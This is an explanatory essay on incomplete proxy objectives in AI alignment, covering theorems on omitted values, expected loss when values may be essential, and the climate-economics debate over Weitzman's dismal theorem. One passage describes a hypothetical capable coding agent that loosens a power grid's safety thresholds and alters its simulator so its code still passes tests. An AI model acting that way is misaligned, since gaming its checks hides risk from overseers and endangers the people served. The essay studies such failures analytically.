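# Expected loss when it is uncertain whether omitted human values are essential

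## Incomplete objectives and essential values

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what people want, and one of its oldest difficulties is that nobody can write down everything people want. Engineers give a system an objective, usually a score to raise, that leaves out some of the things people care about. A system that is skilled enough at raising the score may sacrifice whatever the score leaves out. If gains elsewhere can make up for the sacrifice, it may do only modest harm or even be worthwhile, but if they can't, the result may be a disaster. People disagree about which is true of human values, so it matters how much loss to expect while the disagreement lasts.

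The goal a system actually receives is its *proxy objective*, which includes only some of the things people value. The things it leaves out are *omitted values*. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2019) illustrates both with a robot that is rewarded for each box it carries across a room. The floor is clear during training, but later a vase stands on the route, and the robot ploughs through it because nothing in the reward depends on vases. A hired worker paid by the box would walk round the vase. Her contract does not mention vases either, but she knows that she could lose money, her reputation or her peace of mind by breaking one. The robot's reward has no equivalent of the law and custom that fill the gaps in her contract.

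Even careful designers can leave such gaps. They cannot foresee every circumstance, some things take too much effort to specify, and nobody yet knows how to teach some things to a machine. Sometimes they leave a gap on purpose because they expect to revise the objective later.

How much the broken vase matters is a separate question. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield describe one case in which the boxes hold equipment that trauma patients need urgently and nobody cares about vases, and another in which the vase is sacred to those same patients. The deliveries far outweigh the breakage in the first case, but it is not obvious that any number of boxes would in the second.

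### What happens to the things a proxy leaves out

The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) argued in *Of myths and moonshine* that when a system's objective depends on only some of the variables it can affect, the system will often push the others to extreme values. As with King Midas, he wrote, "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want." Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modeled this problem mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, and most of what follows builds on their model.

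A state of the world in their model is a list of L numbers, one for each attribute that people care about. A utility function U gives each state a single number, higher for better states, and U rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same. Resources are limited. A constraint function C, which also rises with every attribute, measures how much a state uses, and only states with C at or below zero are feasible. Each attribute also has a minimum, which represents an omitted value's *floor*, the lowest level to which it can physically fall.

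The people in the model cannot change the world themselves. They give a machine a proxy utility function that depends on only J of the L attributes (J < L). The machine then moves the world through feasible states so that the proxy score increases towards the highest value the constraint allows, or keeps increasing forever if there is no highest value. The results do not depend on how the machine works internally.

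By Theorem 1, if the process settles into a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum in that state. Suppose some omitted attribute were still above its minimum. Lowering it slightly would leave the proxy score unchanged and free resources to increase an attribute that the proxy includes. That would raise the score, so the state could not be final.

This alone does not show harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that driving the unmentioned attributes to their minimum may not be suboptimal. The minimum might be tolerable, or gains elsewhere might make up for the loss.

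### When the damage has no limit

Theorem 2 gives the conditions under which an incomplete proxy becomes ruinous. For a given level of utility u, however low, optimization is "u-costly" if true utility must end up at or below u once the proxy score has reached its limit. The theorem states that two conditions are equivalent. The first is that, for every u, the set of states that satisfy C and are worth at least u under U is compact. The second is that, for every u, every incomplete proxy and every omitted attribute, optimization is u-costly provided that attribute's minimum is low enough.

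For sets of this kind, compact means closed (the set includes its own edge) and bounded (it does not extend to infinity). The condition therefore means that moving far enough in any direction makes the world either infeasible or worse than u. Because resources are limited, raising one attribute indefinitely means lowering another indefinitely, and compactness guarantees that the loss eventually outweighs the gain.

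The proof that compactness leads to ruin resembles the proof of Theorem 1. The set of feasible states worth at least u is compact, so one of them has the highest proxy score. Lowering an omitted attribute slightly from that state and using the freed resources to raise a mentioned one increases the score, so the new state must lie outside the set and be worth less than u. A machine that keeps raising the score therefore has to leave the set and stay out. The theorem requires a low enough minimum so that there is room to lower the omitted attribute.

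*Against Proxy Optimization* (Neth, 2026), a philosophical study of when maximizing a proxy does harm, gives a two-attribute example that shows why an attribute's minimum value matters. Let x be happiness and y beauty, with true utility x + y, a resource limit of 2^x + 2^y ≤ 20, and neither attribute able to fall below zero. Maximizing a proxy that includes only x leads to x ≈ 4.25 and y = 0, so true utility is about 4.25. That is a loss if the world started at x = y = 3, with utility 6, but a slight gain if it started at x = y = 2, with utility 4, even though beauty falls to zero. Neth credits the gain to the lower bound, which limits how much beauty can be lost.

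If beauty can fall as far as −10, happiness barely improves, because it can never exceed about 4.32, and total utility ends near −5.7. With a minimum of −1,000, it ends near −996. The loss in Theorem 2 is "arbitrary" in the sense that, for any level of badness, some minimum is low enough to reach it. For any given set of minimums, the loss is finite, since U is finite even when every attribute is at its minimum. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's description of the machine's states as "unboundedly undesirable in the limit" therefore goes further than the theorem does for a world with fixed minimums.

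Compactness can also fail, and then an incomplete proxy can be harmless. In another of Neth's examples, the resource limit is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y, and the proxy mentions only y. Giving up a unit of x allows one more unit of y, which is worth twice as much, so the trade always raises true utility and the state that maximises the proxy also maximises true utility.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell explain when the condition would hold in terms of an attribute's sensitivity, the ratio of the extra utility from a little more of the attribute to the extra resources it uses. Compactness follows if three conditions hold together: U and C are both sums of separate terms, one for each attribute; every attribute's sensitivity falls or stays level as the attribute grows, tending to zero; and a unit of any attribute always uses at least some fixed amount of resources. Sensitivity can follow this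 pattern because people enjoy each extra unit less or because each extra unit uses more resources.

One referee for NeurIPS, the machine-learning conference that published the paper, thought that the theorems contained less than they seemed to. The referee paraphrased Theorem 2 as saying that moving arbitrarily far fails to lower utility arbitrarily only if one can move arbitrarily far without lowering it arbitrarily. The referee also complained that the results depend heavily on the assumptions of strict increase. That complaint seems fair, because the assumption about C makes every value compete for the same resources. If keeping an omitted value used no resources, removing it would not raise the proxy score, and Theorem 1 would not apply to it.

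### The content recommender

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell apply the model to a system that chooses what users see online. Its designers care about four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the unweighted sum of the four. The squares of their values can add up to at most 100, representing limits on users' attention and screen space. Revenue is easy to measure, quality and diversity take more effort, and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and quality in the proxy. The system starts from a chronological or random ranking, with diversity and well-being high.

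As the system optimizes, true utility first rises, then levels off, then falls quickly. This happens for all six ways of choosing two attributes for the proxy.

The example shows how gain turns to loss, but it is a poor guide to how large the loss can be. Under that limit on the squares, every attribute stays between −10 and 10, and no feasible state is worth less than −20. If the proxy is simply revenue plus quality, its maximum puts each of them at about 7.1 and the other two attributes at zero, for a total of about 14.1. The best feasible state has all four at 5 and is worth 20. A platform that started at 18 would lose about 4 points, which is a real loss but far from catastrophic. The limit on the squares also violates the model's assumption that lowering an attribute frees resources. Below zero, lowering an attribute further uses up resources, so the machine stops at zero.

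### Two sources of unlimited loss

In the happiness-and-beauty example, the loss grew without limit because beauty could fall without limit. People's tastes were not extreme, since each point of beauty was always worth exactly one point of happiness. Some real attributes may also be unbounded. For instance, the number of people living in misery has no obvious limit if a population can keep growing.

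Other attributes have a minimum, such as zero for food. For these, the loss can be unlimited only if utility falls without limit as the attribute approaches its minimum. If the utility of food is logarithmic, each halving of the supply lowers utility by the same amount, so utility goes to minus infinity as the supply approaches zero. Strictly, this curve does not fit the model, which requires U to be finite everywhere. But if we measure food by the logarithm of the supply instead, the curve becomes a straight line and the minimum moves to minus infinity.

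The two descriptions are mathematically equivalent, but different evidence bears on each. How far an attribute can fall depends on the physical world, while how steeply utility drops as it falls depends on what people value.

A utility function is *bounded below* if no outcome's utility can fall below some fixed number, and *unbounded below* otherwise. Neth points out that the compactness condition in Theorem 2 rules out every utility function that is bounded below. The condition concerns the set of states that satisfy C and have utility at least u. If u is less than the bound, this set contains every state that satisfies C, so it extends downwards without limit and cannot be compact. A lower bound limits the loss from an incomplete proxy but does not make the proxy safe. In Neth's example, an S-shaped curve maps x + y to a utility between 0 and 1, and maximizing the proxy still drives the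 world into a corner that is worse than the balanced optimum.

### Essential values and substitution

A value is *essential* if no feasible gain in other values can make up for losing nearly all of it. Economists usually measure how readily one good makes up for another by the *elasticity of substitution*. This is the percentage change in the ratio of the two goods, at constant utility, for each one per cent change in the rate at which a person would swap one for the other. A high elasticity means that people shift easily between the goods, while an elasticity below 1 means that the goods substitute poorly.

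Suppose a person has 10 units each of x and y, which give a utility of 10, and y then falls to 1 or 0. The table shows how much x would restore the original utility under three standard utility functions.

| Elasticity | Utility | x needed if y falls to 1 | x needed if y falls to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ((√x + √y) / 2)² | about 28 | 40 |
| 1 | √(xy) | 100 | no amount is enough |
| ½ | 2xy / (x + y) | no amount is enough | no amount is enough |

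With an elasticity of ½, utility can never exceed twice the amount of y, so once y falls to 1, even a person with a million units of x is worse off than before. With an elasticity of 2, enough x can make up for the loss of y. Whether y is essential also depends on how much x is feasible. If the world can supply at most 20 units of x, then y is essential even at an elasticity of 2, because making up for the loss takes 28 units.

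Neth proposes a similar condition called Actual Balance. It holds when some omitted feature is above its minimum today and every feasible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today's state. Given Theorem 1, optimizing a proxy that omits the feature must then end in a state worse than today's, if the process converges.

Actual Balance depends only on how states are ranked from worse to better, so any rescaling of utility that keeps the ranking leaves the condition intact. The utility in the bottom row of the table is never less than zero. Its logarithm ranks every state in the same order but is unbounded below. In both versions y is essential, but losing all of y reduces utility by 10 in the first and by an infinite amount in the second. If a value is essential, losing it is therefore a loss overall, but the size of that loss depends on a further claim about the utility scale.

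### Loss and expected loss

Loss here is always measured from the state of the world before optimization begins. Neth defines both this measure and one relative to the best feasible state, and the same outcome can be a gain on the first and a loss on the second. In his example, the best feasible state is worth about 6.6 and the proxy delivers about 4.25, so the loss relative to the best feasible state is about 2.4 regardless of the initial state. Relative to the initial state, the loss is 1.75 if that state is worth 6, and −0.25, a gain, if it is worth 4.

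Measuring loss from the starting state fits the question of whether to run the system at all. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) make a similar choice in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. They confine the designer's reward to the range from −1 to 1 and call an outcome catastrophic when it falls below a certain threshold. That threshold is no higher than what they call the contemporary value, which is roughly the value of the designer's situation before anyone deploys an AI.

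A *credence* is the probability that a person assigns to a claim, and the claims that matter here are rival accounts of what humans value. On one account an omitted value is essential, and on another it is easy to replace. The *expected loss* is the loss under each account, multiplied by the credence in that account and summed. With two accounts and a credence p that the value is essential:

expected loss = p × (loss if essential) + (1 − p) × (loss if replaceable)

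Suppose a machine takes a person from 10 units each of x and y to 30 units of x and 1 of y. If the elasticity of substitution is 2, her utility rises from 10 to about 10.5, a gain of 0.5. If it is ½, her utility falls to about 1.9, a loss of 8.1. If she has 90 per cent credence in the higher elasticity and 10 per cent in the lower, her expected loss is about 0.37, even though she thinks the machine probably made her slightly better off. This calculation assumes that one point of utility means the same thing under both accounts, which neither account establishes.

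### What the theorems leave open

Theorem 2 shows that any fixed incomplete proxy produces arbitrarily large losses if human utility and the world's resources together satisfy a compactness condition and an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also study ways to avoid these losses, such as holding the omitted attributes fixed or letting people correct the proxy as they go, but they do not estimate how likely the theorem's conditions are to hold.

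Later work identifies more ways an objective can fail but does not close this gap. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that include every attribute and err only in their relative weights. In its example, a restaurant's AI system cares about both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, and a wrong exchange rate between the two is enough to eliminate satisfaction entirely. The results assume bounded value, so they do not depend on infinite losses, but they prove only that bad proxies exist. As Cross and colleagues acknowledge, calculating a probability of catastrophe would require a distribution over the proxies that training might produce, and their model has none.

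That missing distribution concerns the machine. Calculating the expected loss also requires a credence about whether anything else can replace the human values a proxy omits, and whether human utility has a lower limit. The theorems take the shape of human utility as given, so that credence has to come from another source.

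## The case that a modest credence in essential values settles the expected loss

Nobody has a well-founded credence that a particular omitted value is essential, but there is an argument that a rough one is enough. Suppose losing an essential value is hundreds of times worse than losing a replaceable one. Then a person who is 99 per cent sure that the value is replaceable still gets most of her expected loss from the other 1 per cent. She can tell which possibility she should worry about without knowing whether the right figure is 1 per cent or 5.

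### The argument in premises

Step by step, the argument runs as follows.

1. An AI system optimizes a proxy objective that omits some value, and it optimizes strongly enough to push that value close to its floor.
2. The floor is low, so very little of the value remains there.
3. If the value is essential, the loss at the floor, L_E, is very large. If other goods can substitute for it, the loss, L_S, is moderate.
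4. The two accounts share one utility scale, so L_E and L_S are comparable numbers.
5. A person who is unsure which account is right should weigh each loss by her credence in it. If p is her credence that the value is essential, her expected loss is p·L_E + (1 − p)·L_S.
6. Her p is modest, perhaps 1 per cent, but well above L_S / (L_E + L_S).
7. Therefore most of her expected loss comes from the possibility that the value is essential, and that loss is large even though she thinks the possibility unlikely.

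The threshold in premise 6 is the *break-even credence*. Essentiality contributes p·L_E to the expected loss, and substitutability contributes (1 − p)·L_S. Setting the two contributions equal and solving for p gives:

break-even credence = L_S / (L_E + L_S)

When L_E is much larger than L_S, the break-even credence is approximately L_S / L_E. If losing a value is a thousand times as bad when the value is essential, the break-even credence is about 0.1 per cent. At a credence of 1 per cent, the essential account contributes about ten times as much to the expected loss as the other account.

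Under Premise 5, people should treat uncertainty about human values the way they already treat uncertainty about facts. A homeowner who is almost certain that her house will not burn down this year still considers the risk of fire when she decides what insurance is worth to her.

### Two goods and two accounts

Suppose a system controls two goods, x and y, which start at 1 each, and its proxy mentions only x. Resources allow it to gain two units of x for every unit of y it gives up. After giving up an amount t of y, it has moved the world from (1, 1) to (1 + 2t, 1 − t). True utility is u(x) + u(y), and there are two accounts of u:

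- If the goods are substitutable, u(c) = 2(√c − 1), which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution of 2.
- If y is essential, u(c) = 1 − 1/c, which corresponds to an elasticity of ½.

Both formulas give the starting world a utility of zero. They also give each good a starting marginal utility of 1, meaning that a small gain in it adds one point of utility per unit. As a good becomes scarcer, its marginal utility rises faster on the essential account, where it is 1/c², than on the substitutable account, where it is 1/√c. When only 0.01 of a good remains, its marginal utility is 10,000 on the essential account and 10 on the substitutable one.

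If y has a floor of 0.01 and the system reaches it, y falls by 0.99 and x rises to 2.98. If the goods are substitutable, the extra x is worth 1.45 and the lost y was worth 1.80, so the net loss is 0.35. If y is essential, the extra x is worth 0.66 and the lost y was worth 99, so the net loss is 98.3. The table gives the results for this floor and for a floor of 0.0001.

| Floor of y | Loss if substitutable | Loss if essential | Expected loss at 1% credence in essentiality | Share of it due to essentiality | Break-even credence |
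|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.35 | 98.3 | 1.33 | 74% | 0.35% |
| 0.0001 | 0.52 | 9,998 | 100.5 | 99.5% | 0.005% |

On the substitutable account, losing all of y and getting nothing in return would be a loss of 2 points. For a person with 1 per cent credence in essentiality, the expected loss is about two-thirds of that when the floor is 0.01, and about fifty times that when the floor is 0.0001.

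A modest credence in essential values does not settle the size of the expected loss, because above the break-even credence the expected loss is roughly p·L_E and still grows in proportion to p. With the floor at 0.0001, the expected loss is about 10 for someone whose credence is 0.1 per cent and about 1,000 for someone whose credence is 10 per cent. Their estimates differ by a factor of 100, but both people agree that the substitutable account hardly contributes to the expected loss, and that this loss far exceeds anything a believer in substitution would expect.

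In this example x can never exceed 3, but on the substitutable account it would have to reach 4 to make up for losing all of y. By the strict definition, y is therefore essential on both accounts, and both count the final state as a loss. "Substitutable" here describes how readily x makes up for y. The extra x recovers about four-fifths of the value lost with y on the substitutable account, and less than 1 per cent on the other.

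Since the system causes a loss on both accounts, the credence affects only how much a person should give up to prevent it. The credence can determine whether to run the system when one account implies a gain and the other a loss. Suppose each unit of y can be exchanged for eight units of x instead of two, and the floor on y stays at 0.01. The system then ends with x at 8.92, which is a gain of about 2.2 on the substitutable account and a loss of about 98 on the essential account. The expected change in utility is zero when the credence in the essential account is about 2.2 per cent. Anyone with a higher credence should refuse the system, even if she thinks it will very probably do good.

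A person can also ask how much x the system must deliver before she would accept it. With the floor at 0.01, a person certain of substitution would accept it once x reached 3.6, while a person with 1 per cent credence in essentiality would require about 5.7. Lowering the floor to 0.0001 raises the first figure only to just under 4 and the second to about 2,750. The second person would accept the system at that level of x, but a world with limited resources may be unable to provide it.

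### Why a lower floor lowers the break-even credence

On the essential account, reducing y to the floor, f, causes a loss of 1/f − 1 points. The extra x adds at most two-thirds of a point in this example, so for small f the net loss is roughly 1/f. On the substitutable account, the loss from reducing y is at most 2 points, and the extra x makes up most of that. As f approaches zero, the net loss levels off at 4 − 2√3, or about 0.54.

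The break-even credence is therefore about 0.54 × f when the floor f is small. Lowering the floor tenfold makes the essential loss ten times larger but barely changes the substitutable loss, so the break-even credence falls about tenfold. The approximation is poor at f = 0.01, where it gives 0.54 per cent but the true figure is 0.35 per cent, because the substitutable loss has not yet levelled off. It is nearly exact at f = 0.0001.

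This strict proportion depends on setting the essential account's elasticity to exactly ½. For any elasticity σ below 1, the essential loss grows roughly as f raised to the power 1 − 1/σ, which is 1/f when σ = ½. When σ is closer to 1, the loss grows much more slowly. The next table keeps the substitutable account fixed and varies the essential account's elasticity, again matching marginal utility at the start.

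| Elasticity on the essential account | Break-even, floor 0.01 | Break-even, floor 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| ½ | 0.35% | 0.005% |
| 0.8 | 4.3% | 1.5% |
| 1 (logarithmic utility) | 9.0% | 6.0% |

In all three rows no feasible amount of x makes up for the loss of y, so y is essential in each. But a 1 per cent credence accounts for a much smaller share of the expected loss in the lower rows, and only 18 per cent of it when the elasticity is 0.8 and the floor is 0.01. At that elasticity, lowering the floor a hundredfold divides the break-even credence by about three. In the logarithmic case, it reduces the break-even credence by only a third. The argument therefore needs some credence in a *steeply* essential value, one with an elasticity well below 1. A 1 per cent credence that nothing can fully replace the value is not enough to settle the expected loss.

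### What else has to hold

The argument requires the system to get close to the floor. By Theorem 1 of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, a process that settles down ends with every omitted attribute at its floor, but the theorem puts no bound on how long this takes. Neth stresses that nobody can know how fast a system approaches its end point without substantive assumptions about its path. If people switch the system off when y has fallen to 0.2, the essential loss is 3.4 rather than 98.3.

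Adding y to the proxy does not necessarily keep the system away from the floor. If the designer uses x + y, the proxy has the right exchange rate at the start, where a little more x is worth as much as a little more y under both the proxy and the true values. But the system can trade one unit of y for two of x, and each trade raises the proxy score by one, so it still drives y to the floor. The proxy's exchange rate stays constant while the true one changes as y becomes scarce.

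Cross and colleagues prove a general result about proxies like this one, whose only errors are in the weights. The frontier of a bounded set of feasible states consists of the states from which nobody can raise one attribute without lowering another. There is a proxy of this kind whose optimization brings true utility down to η or below if and only if some frontier state is worth η or less to people. In the two-good example, the frontier includes the state with y at 0.01, which is worth −98.3 if y is essential. So premise 1 does not strictly need an omission, since a wrong weight is enough.

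Marklund and colleagues give a further reason to doubt that longer objectives would solve the problem. They put a lower bound on how much information about the designer's true preferences a proxy must contain for a very capable agent to maximize it without causing catastrophe. The bound is roughly the number of bits needed to specify one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the designer has to list, since any one of them may turn out to be impossible to reach. For a coding agent that maintains a company's software, they guess that one outcome might take terabytes to describe and that the list might need millions or billions of entries.

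To get that bound, the main theorem makes the strong assumption that the rewards of different outcomes are independent. Learning that one outcome is terrible therefore gives an agent no information about an almost identical one. Marklund and colleagues relax this by grouping outcomes into clusters with equal rewards and argue that the bound stays very large, but rewards in different clusters are still independent. Human preferences surely have more pattern than that, which a system could learn a lot from. The result makes premise 1 more plausible for fixed objectives, but it doesn't show that every feasible objective leads to the floor.

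Two of the argument's other premises rest on choices that neither account of value requires. Premise 3 depends on the choice of utility index, since 2xy / (x + y) ranks the states exactly as the essential account does but never falls below zero. Premise 4 depends on the decision to set the two accounts' marginal utilities equal at the start.

### Small steps help on both accounts

Nothing so far counts against using the system a little. At the start, giving up a small amount of y yields twice as much x, and a unit of either good is worth one point, so the first steps gain about two points for every point lost, whether or not y is essential. The table follows the original path, which adds two units of x for each unit of y given up.

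| y | x | Change in utility if substitutable | Change if essential | Expected change at 1% credence in essentiality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1.2 | +0.09 | +0.06 | +0.09 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | +0.24 | −0.50 | +0.24 |
| 0.2 | 2.6 | +0.12 | −3.4 | +0.08 |
| 0.1 | 2.8 | −0.02 | −8.4 | −0.10 |
| 0.01 | 2.98 | −0.35 | −98.3 | −1.33 |

If y is essential, the world stays better than it was at the start until y falls to 0.75. If the goods are substitutable, it stays better until y falls to about 0.11. For a person with 1 per cent credence in essentiality, expected utility stays above its starting level until y falls to about 0.14. Her small credence barely changes the point at which expected utility drops below its starting level, but it greatly increases the expected loss if the system continues past that point.

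The share of the expected loss that comes from essentiality can be misleading. With y at 0.1, the 1 per cent credence accounts for 80 per cent of the expected loss, compared with 74 per cent at 0.01. But the expected loss at 0.1 is only about a tenth of a point, less than a twelfth of its size at 0.01. Essentiality dominates at 0.1 mainly because the substitutable loss is almost zero there. Once y is low enough for both accounts to give a loss, the break-even credence never exceeds 0.8 per cent, however near or far the floor is. A low break-even credence is a reason for concern only when L_E is also large in absolute terms.

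Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's Theorem 3 explains the early gains in terms of sensitivity, the utility gained per unit of resources. In the example, giving up one unit of y frees enough resources for two units of x, so the starting sensitivity is 1 for x and ½ for y. The theorem covers a proxy that includes only the most sensitive attributes and values them as true utility does when the omitted attributes are at their starting levels. Close enough to the starting state, any move that raises such a proxy also raises true utility. As y falls, x stops being the more sensitive good when y reaches 0.5 on the substitutable account and about 0.88 on the essential one. After that, each further step lowers true utility.

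The theorem guarantees that a safe neighbourhood exists but doesn't give its size, which is what the two accounts differ on. It also requires an efficient system, one that lowers omitted attributes only as far as its proxy gains need. Without that condition, a system could destroy a great deal of y for a trivial gain in x, so its score would rise while true utility fell from the start.

Marklund and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a different model. They imagine a coding agent that runs the software for an energy grid and scores well when there are few outages and its code passes simulated tests. An incompetent agent would do little harm because it would struggle to get a change accepted. A highly capable one might reduce outages by loosening the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that its code still passes. The grid would then face a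 serious risk of a catastrophic blackout.

A further theorem, called Goldilocks' Law, concerns an agent that trades its proxy off against a penalty for departing from a baseline way of behaving. The baseline is the best available to an agent that knows nothing about the world or the designer's wishes. A number λ sets how much the proxy counts, so a higher λ means more optimization pressure. However little information the proxy is allowed to carry, there is some proxy and some λ above zero with which the agent does better than the baseline, provided that some of the baseline behaviours that look equally good would turn out better than others.

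That result shows only that a suitable proxy and a suitable λ exist, so a designer would still have to find them. In the two-good example, the right amount of pressure would leave y above 0.75 if y is essential and could safely take it much lower if it is not. A designer who is unsure whether y is essential is therefore also unsure how much pressure is safe.

### The same reasoning elsewhere

Philosophers have studied similar arguments in population ethics, which asks how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. Greaves and Ord, in *Moral uncertainty about population axiology*, consider a person who is unsure which theory of such comparisons is right and weights each theory's evaluation by her credence in it. As the number of lives at stake grows, she increasingly favours the options preferred under the Total view and the Critical Level view, even if she thinks both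 unlikely. The Total view adds up everyone's well-being, and the Critical Level view adds up how far each person's well-being exceeds some fixed level. The number of lives has the same effect as the depth of the floor in the two-good example, because it raises the stakes under some theories much faster than under others, until the credences hardly matter.

A closer parallel comes from economics. In *Valuation of natural capital under uncertain substitutability*, Gollier (2018) considers a service that nature provides in constant quantity while people's consumption grows tenfold over a century. In his model, each 1 per cent rise in consumption raises the price people will pay for an extra unit of the service by 1 per cent divided by the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily other goods can replace the service. With an elasticity of 1, the price rises tenfold over the century.

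Gollier then supposes that the elasticity is unknown, with two equally likely possibilities. Either substitution is perfect and the price does not rise, or the elasticity is ½ and the price rises a hundredfold. The expected price is about 50 times its starting level. This is five times the figure for a known elasticity of 1, although the price's average response to consumption is the same as it is with that elasticity. Nearly all of the 50 comes from the case in which substitution is poor.

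A credence of one half is not modest, but by the break-even formula, a credence of 1 in 101, or just under 1 per cent, would be enough for poor substitution to account for half of the expected price in Gollier's example. The example also avoids one of the difficulties in the two-good case. Gollier measures both prices in units of consumption at the same future date, so he does not need to match the scales of two utility functions. But his figures give the price of one more unit of a service that still exists, not the cost of losing nearly all of it.

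## The same argument in the economics of climate and natural capital

In the two-good example, nearly all of the expected loss came from an unlikely account on which utility plunges as a good runs out. Climate economists have debated arguments with the same structure since the late 2000s. They have extended the mathematics to a case where the expected loss is infinite, and much of their dispute is about how to interpret that result.

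### An unknown spread and an infinite expectation

Martin Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009) considers a world with two periods, the present and a future about two centuries away. Consumption today is 1. Future consumption, C, is what remains after climate damage, and its size is uncertain. Utility is C^(1−η)/(1−η), where η measures aversion to risk. Weitzman takes η = 2 as a plausible value, which makes utility −1/C. Apart from an added constant, this is the essential account's utility function in the two-good example, and it falls without limit as C approaches zero.

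He asks how much present consumption people would give up for one extra unit of consumption that is certain to arrive in the future. Apart from a discount for impatience, the answer is the expected marginal utility of future consumption. Marginal utility is C^(−η), or 1/C² when η = 2, so futures with very low consumption count heavily.

1. Suppose the logarithm of C follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, with a known mean and a known spread s. Expected marginal utility is finite, because the probability of a very poor future shrinks faster than marginal utility rises.
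2. In practice nobody knows s. People estimate it from n observations, which Weitzman likens to the findings of n studies, together with a prior belief that weights each value of s by s^(−k).
3. Averaging the bell curves over all the values of s that the observations allow gives a different distribution, known as Student's t. It looks much like a bell curve near the centre, but it has *fat tails*: the probability of an extreme value y of log consumption shrinks only as a power of y, roughly |y|^(−(n+k)).
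4. Marginal utility equals e^(−ηy), so it rises exponentially as log consumption falls. An exponential eventually outruns any power, and the expectation is infinite however large n and k are.

Weitzman's *dismal theorem* extends this result from the bell curve to almost any starting distribution. The table shows the mechanism for η = 2, with the average future equal to the present, an estimated spread of 1, ten observations and k = 0. The last two columns give marginal utility times probability density, scaled so that the density at today's consumption is 1.

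| Future consumption | Marginal utility | Weighted, spread known | Weighted, spread estimated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 7.1 | 12 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 0.25 | 34 |
| 0.001 | 1 million | 0.00004 | 156 |
| 0.0001 | 100 million | 0.00000000004 | 1,304 |

If people know the spread of possible future consumption, futures with less than 1 per cent of today's consumption hardly matter, but if they have to estimate the spread, each further tenfold fall in consumption matters more than the one before.

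With more data, the expectation is still infinite, but only because of futures that have no physical meaning. With 100 observations, the weighted figure at 0.0001 is only a few millionths, and it does not rise back above 1 until consumption falls to about 10^−55 of today's level.

The theorem concerns the price of a sure unit of future consumption, which can be infinite even when the expected loss is finite. With η = ½, utility is 2√C, so losing everything from a starting point of C = 1 lowers utility by only 2 points, but marginal utility still goes to infinity as C approaches zero. An infinite expected loss requires η above 1. The threshold is the same in the two-good example, where a 1 per cent credence could dominate only if the value was more steeply essential than logarithmic utility makes it.

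### The value-of-life cap

People accept small risks of death for modest gains, so they do not act as if dying were infinitely bad. Weitzman uses this fact to set a lowest level of consumption, D, at which people starve. He gives death a utility of zero and ties D to a parameter λ, which works like the *value of a statistical life*, the rate at which people demand extra consumption in return for an extra probability of death. When η = 2, D = 1/(1 + λ).

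Studies of ordinary risks suggest that a life is worth very roughly 100 times a person's consumption. If λ is 100, D is about 0.01. For climate change, λ would have to reflect the value of civilization, or of life on Earth, and Weitzman presumes that it is much higher. If λ is 1,000, D is about 0.001.

The cap has a direct counterpart in the two-good example. A fall in consumption from 1 to D lowers utility by 1/D − 1 points, which equals λ. With a floor of 0.01 on y, the essential loss was about 99 points before counting the extra x, which in effect set the value of life at 99 times consumption. With a floor of 0.0001, the figure was 9,999. Few people would be sure which of those numbers to use for the loss of something they care about.

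With the cap in place, the expectation is finite, but its size depends on the cap. Weitzman gives an example in which λ is 1,000 and the probability of a life-ending catastrophe is 0.5 per cent. People would then give up about 83 per cent of their consumption to remove the risk. This share is qλ/(1 + qλ), where q is the probability of catastrophe, so at the same 0.5 per cent probability they would give up 33 per cent if λ is 100 and 98 per cent if λ is 10,000. The share depends only on the product of the probability and the size of the worst case, just as only p·L_E matters in the argument about omitted values.

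Weitzman argues that λ is not just one more number to measure, because its effect depends on the amount of data. Enough data will bring the expectation close to its true value under any fixed cap, but with any fixed amount of data, a high enough cap will make the expectation as large as one likes. He therefore thinks that the cap matters less for asteroids, whose orbits and past collisions astronomers know fairly well, and a great deal for climate change, where past experience is a poor guide to extremes.

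### Nordhaus's objections and Weitzman's replies

William Nordhaus, a pioneer of climate economics, accepted that the choice of probability distribution matters. But in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009), he argued that the theorem's conditions are too limited for it to cover most uncertain situations.

Nordhaus's later draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events* (2010), makes this precise with a simpler model. Suppose that, for small c, the chance of consumption falling below c is proportional to c^a, so a smaller a means a fatter tail. Expected utility is finite if η is less than a + 1. For example, it is finite when a = 2.5 and η = 2.5, but infinite when a = 2 and η = 3.5. A fat tail therefore does not make expected utility infinite unless people are also very averse to risk.

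This is consistent with Weitzman's derivation because the two models put the fat tail in different variables. In Weitzman's model, the logarithm of consumption has the fat tail. A power law in consumption gives only an exponential tail in the logarithm, which is much thinner than the tail of Student's t. The mathematics alone does not determine which variable has the fat tail.

Nordhaus looked for evidence in economic history, using data on output per person for 188 countries from 1950 to 2007. He examined declines over ten-year periods and, for declines of at least about 15 per cent, estimated a at 4.2. He concluded that if a is 3, the expectation would be infinite only with a risk aversion of 4 or more, which is higher than people normally show.

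The margin is narrower than that suggests. When Nordhaus looked only at the 30 largest declines over periods of 5 to 25 years, his estimate of a was 2.3, which lowers the threshold to about 3.3, close to the risk aversion of 3 that economists sometimes use. His data also cover collapses in single countries, while others could still trade and send aid, so they are weak evidence about a global collapse.

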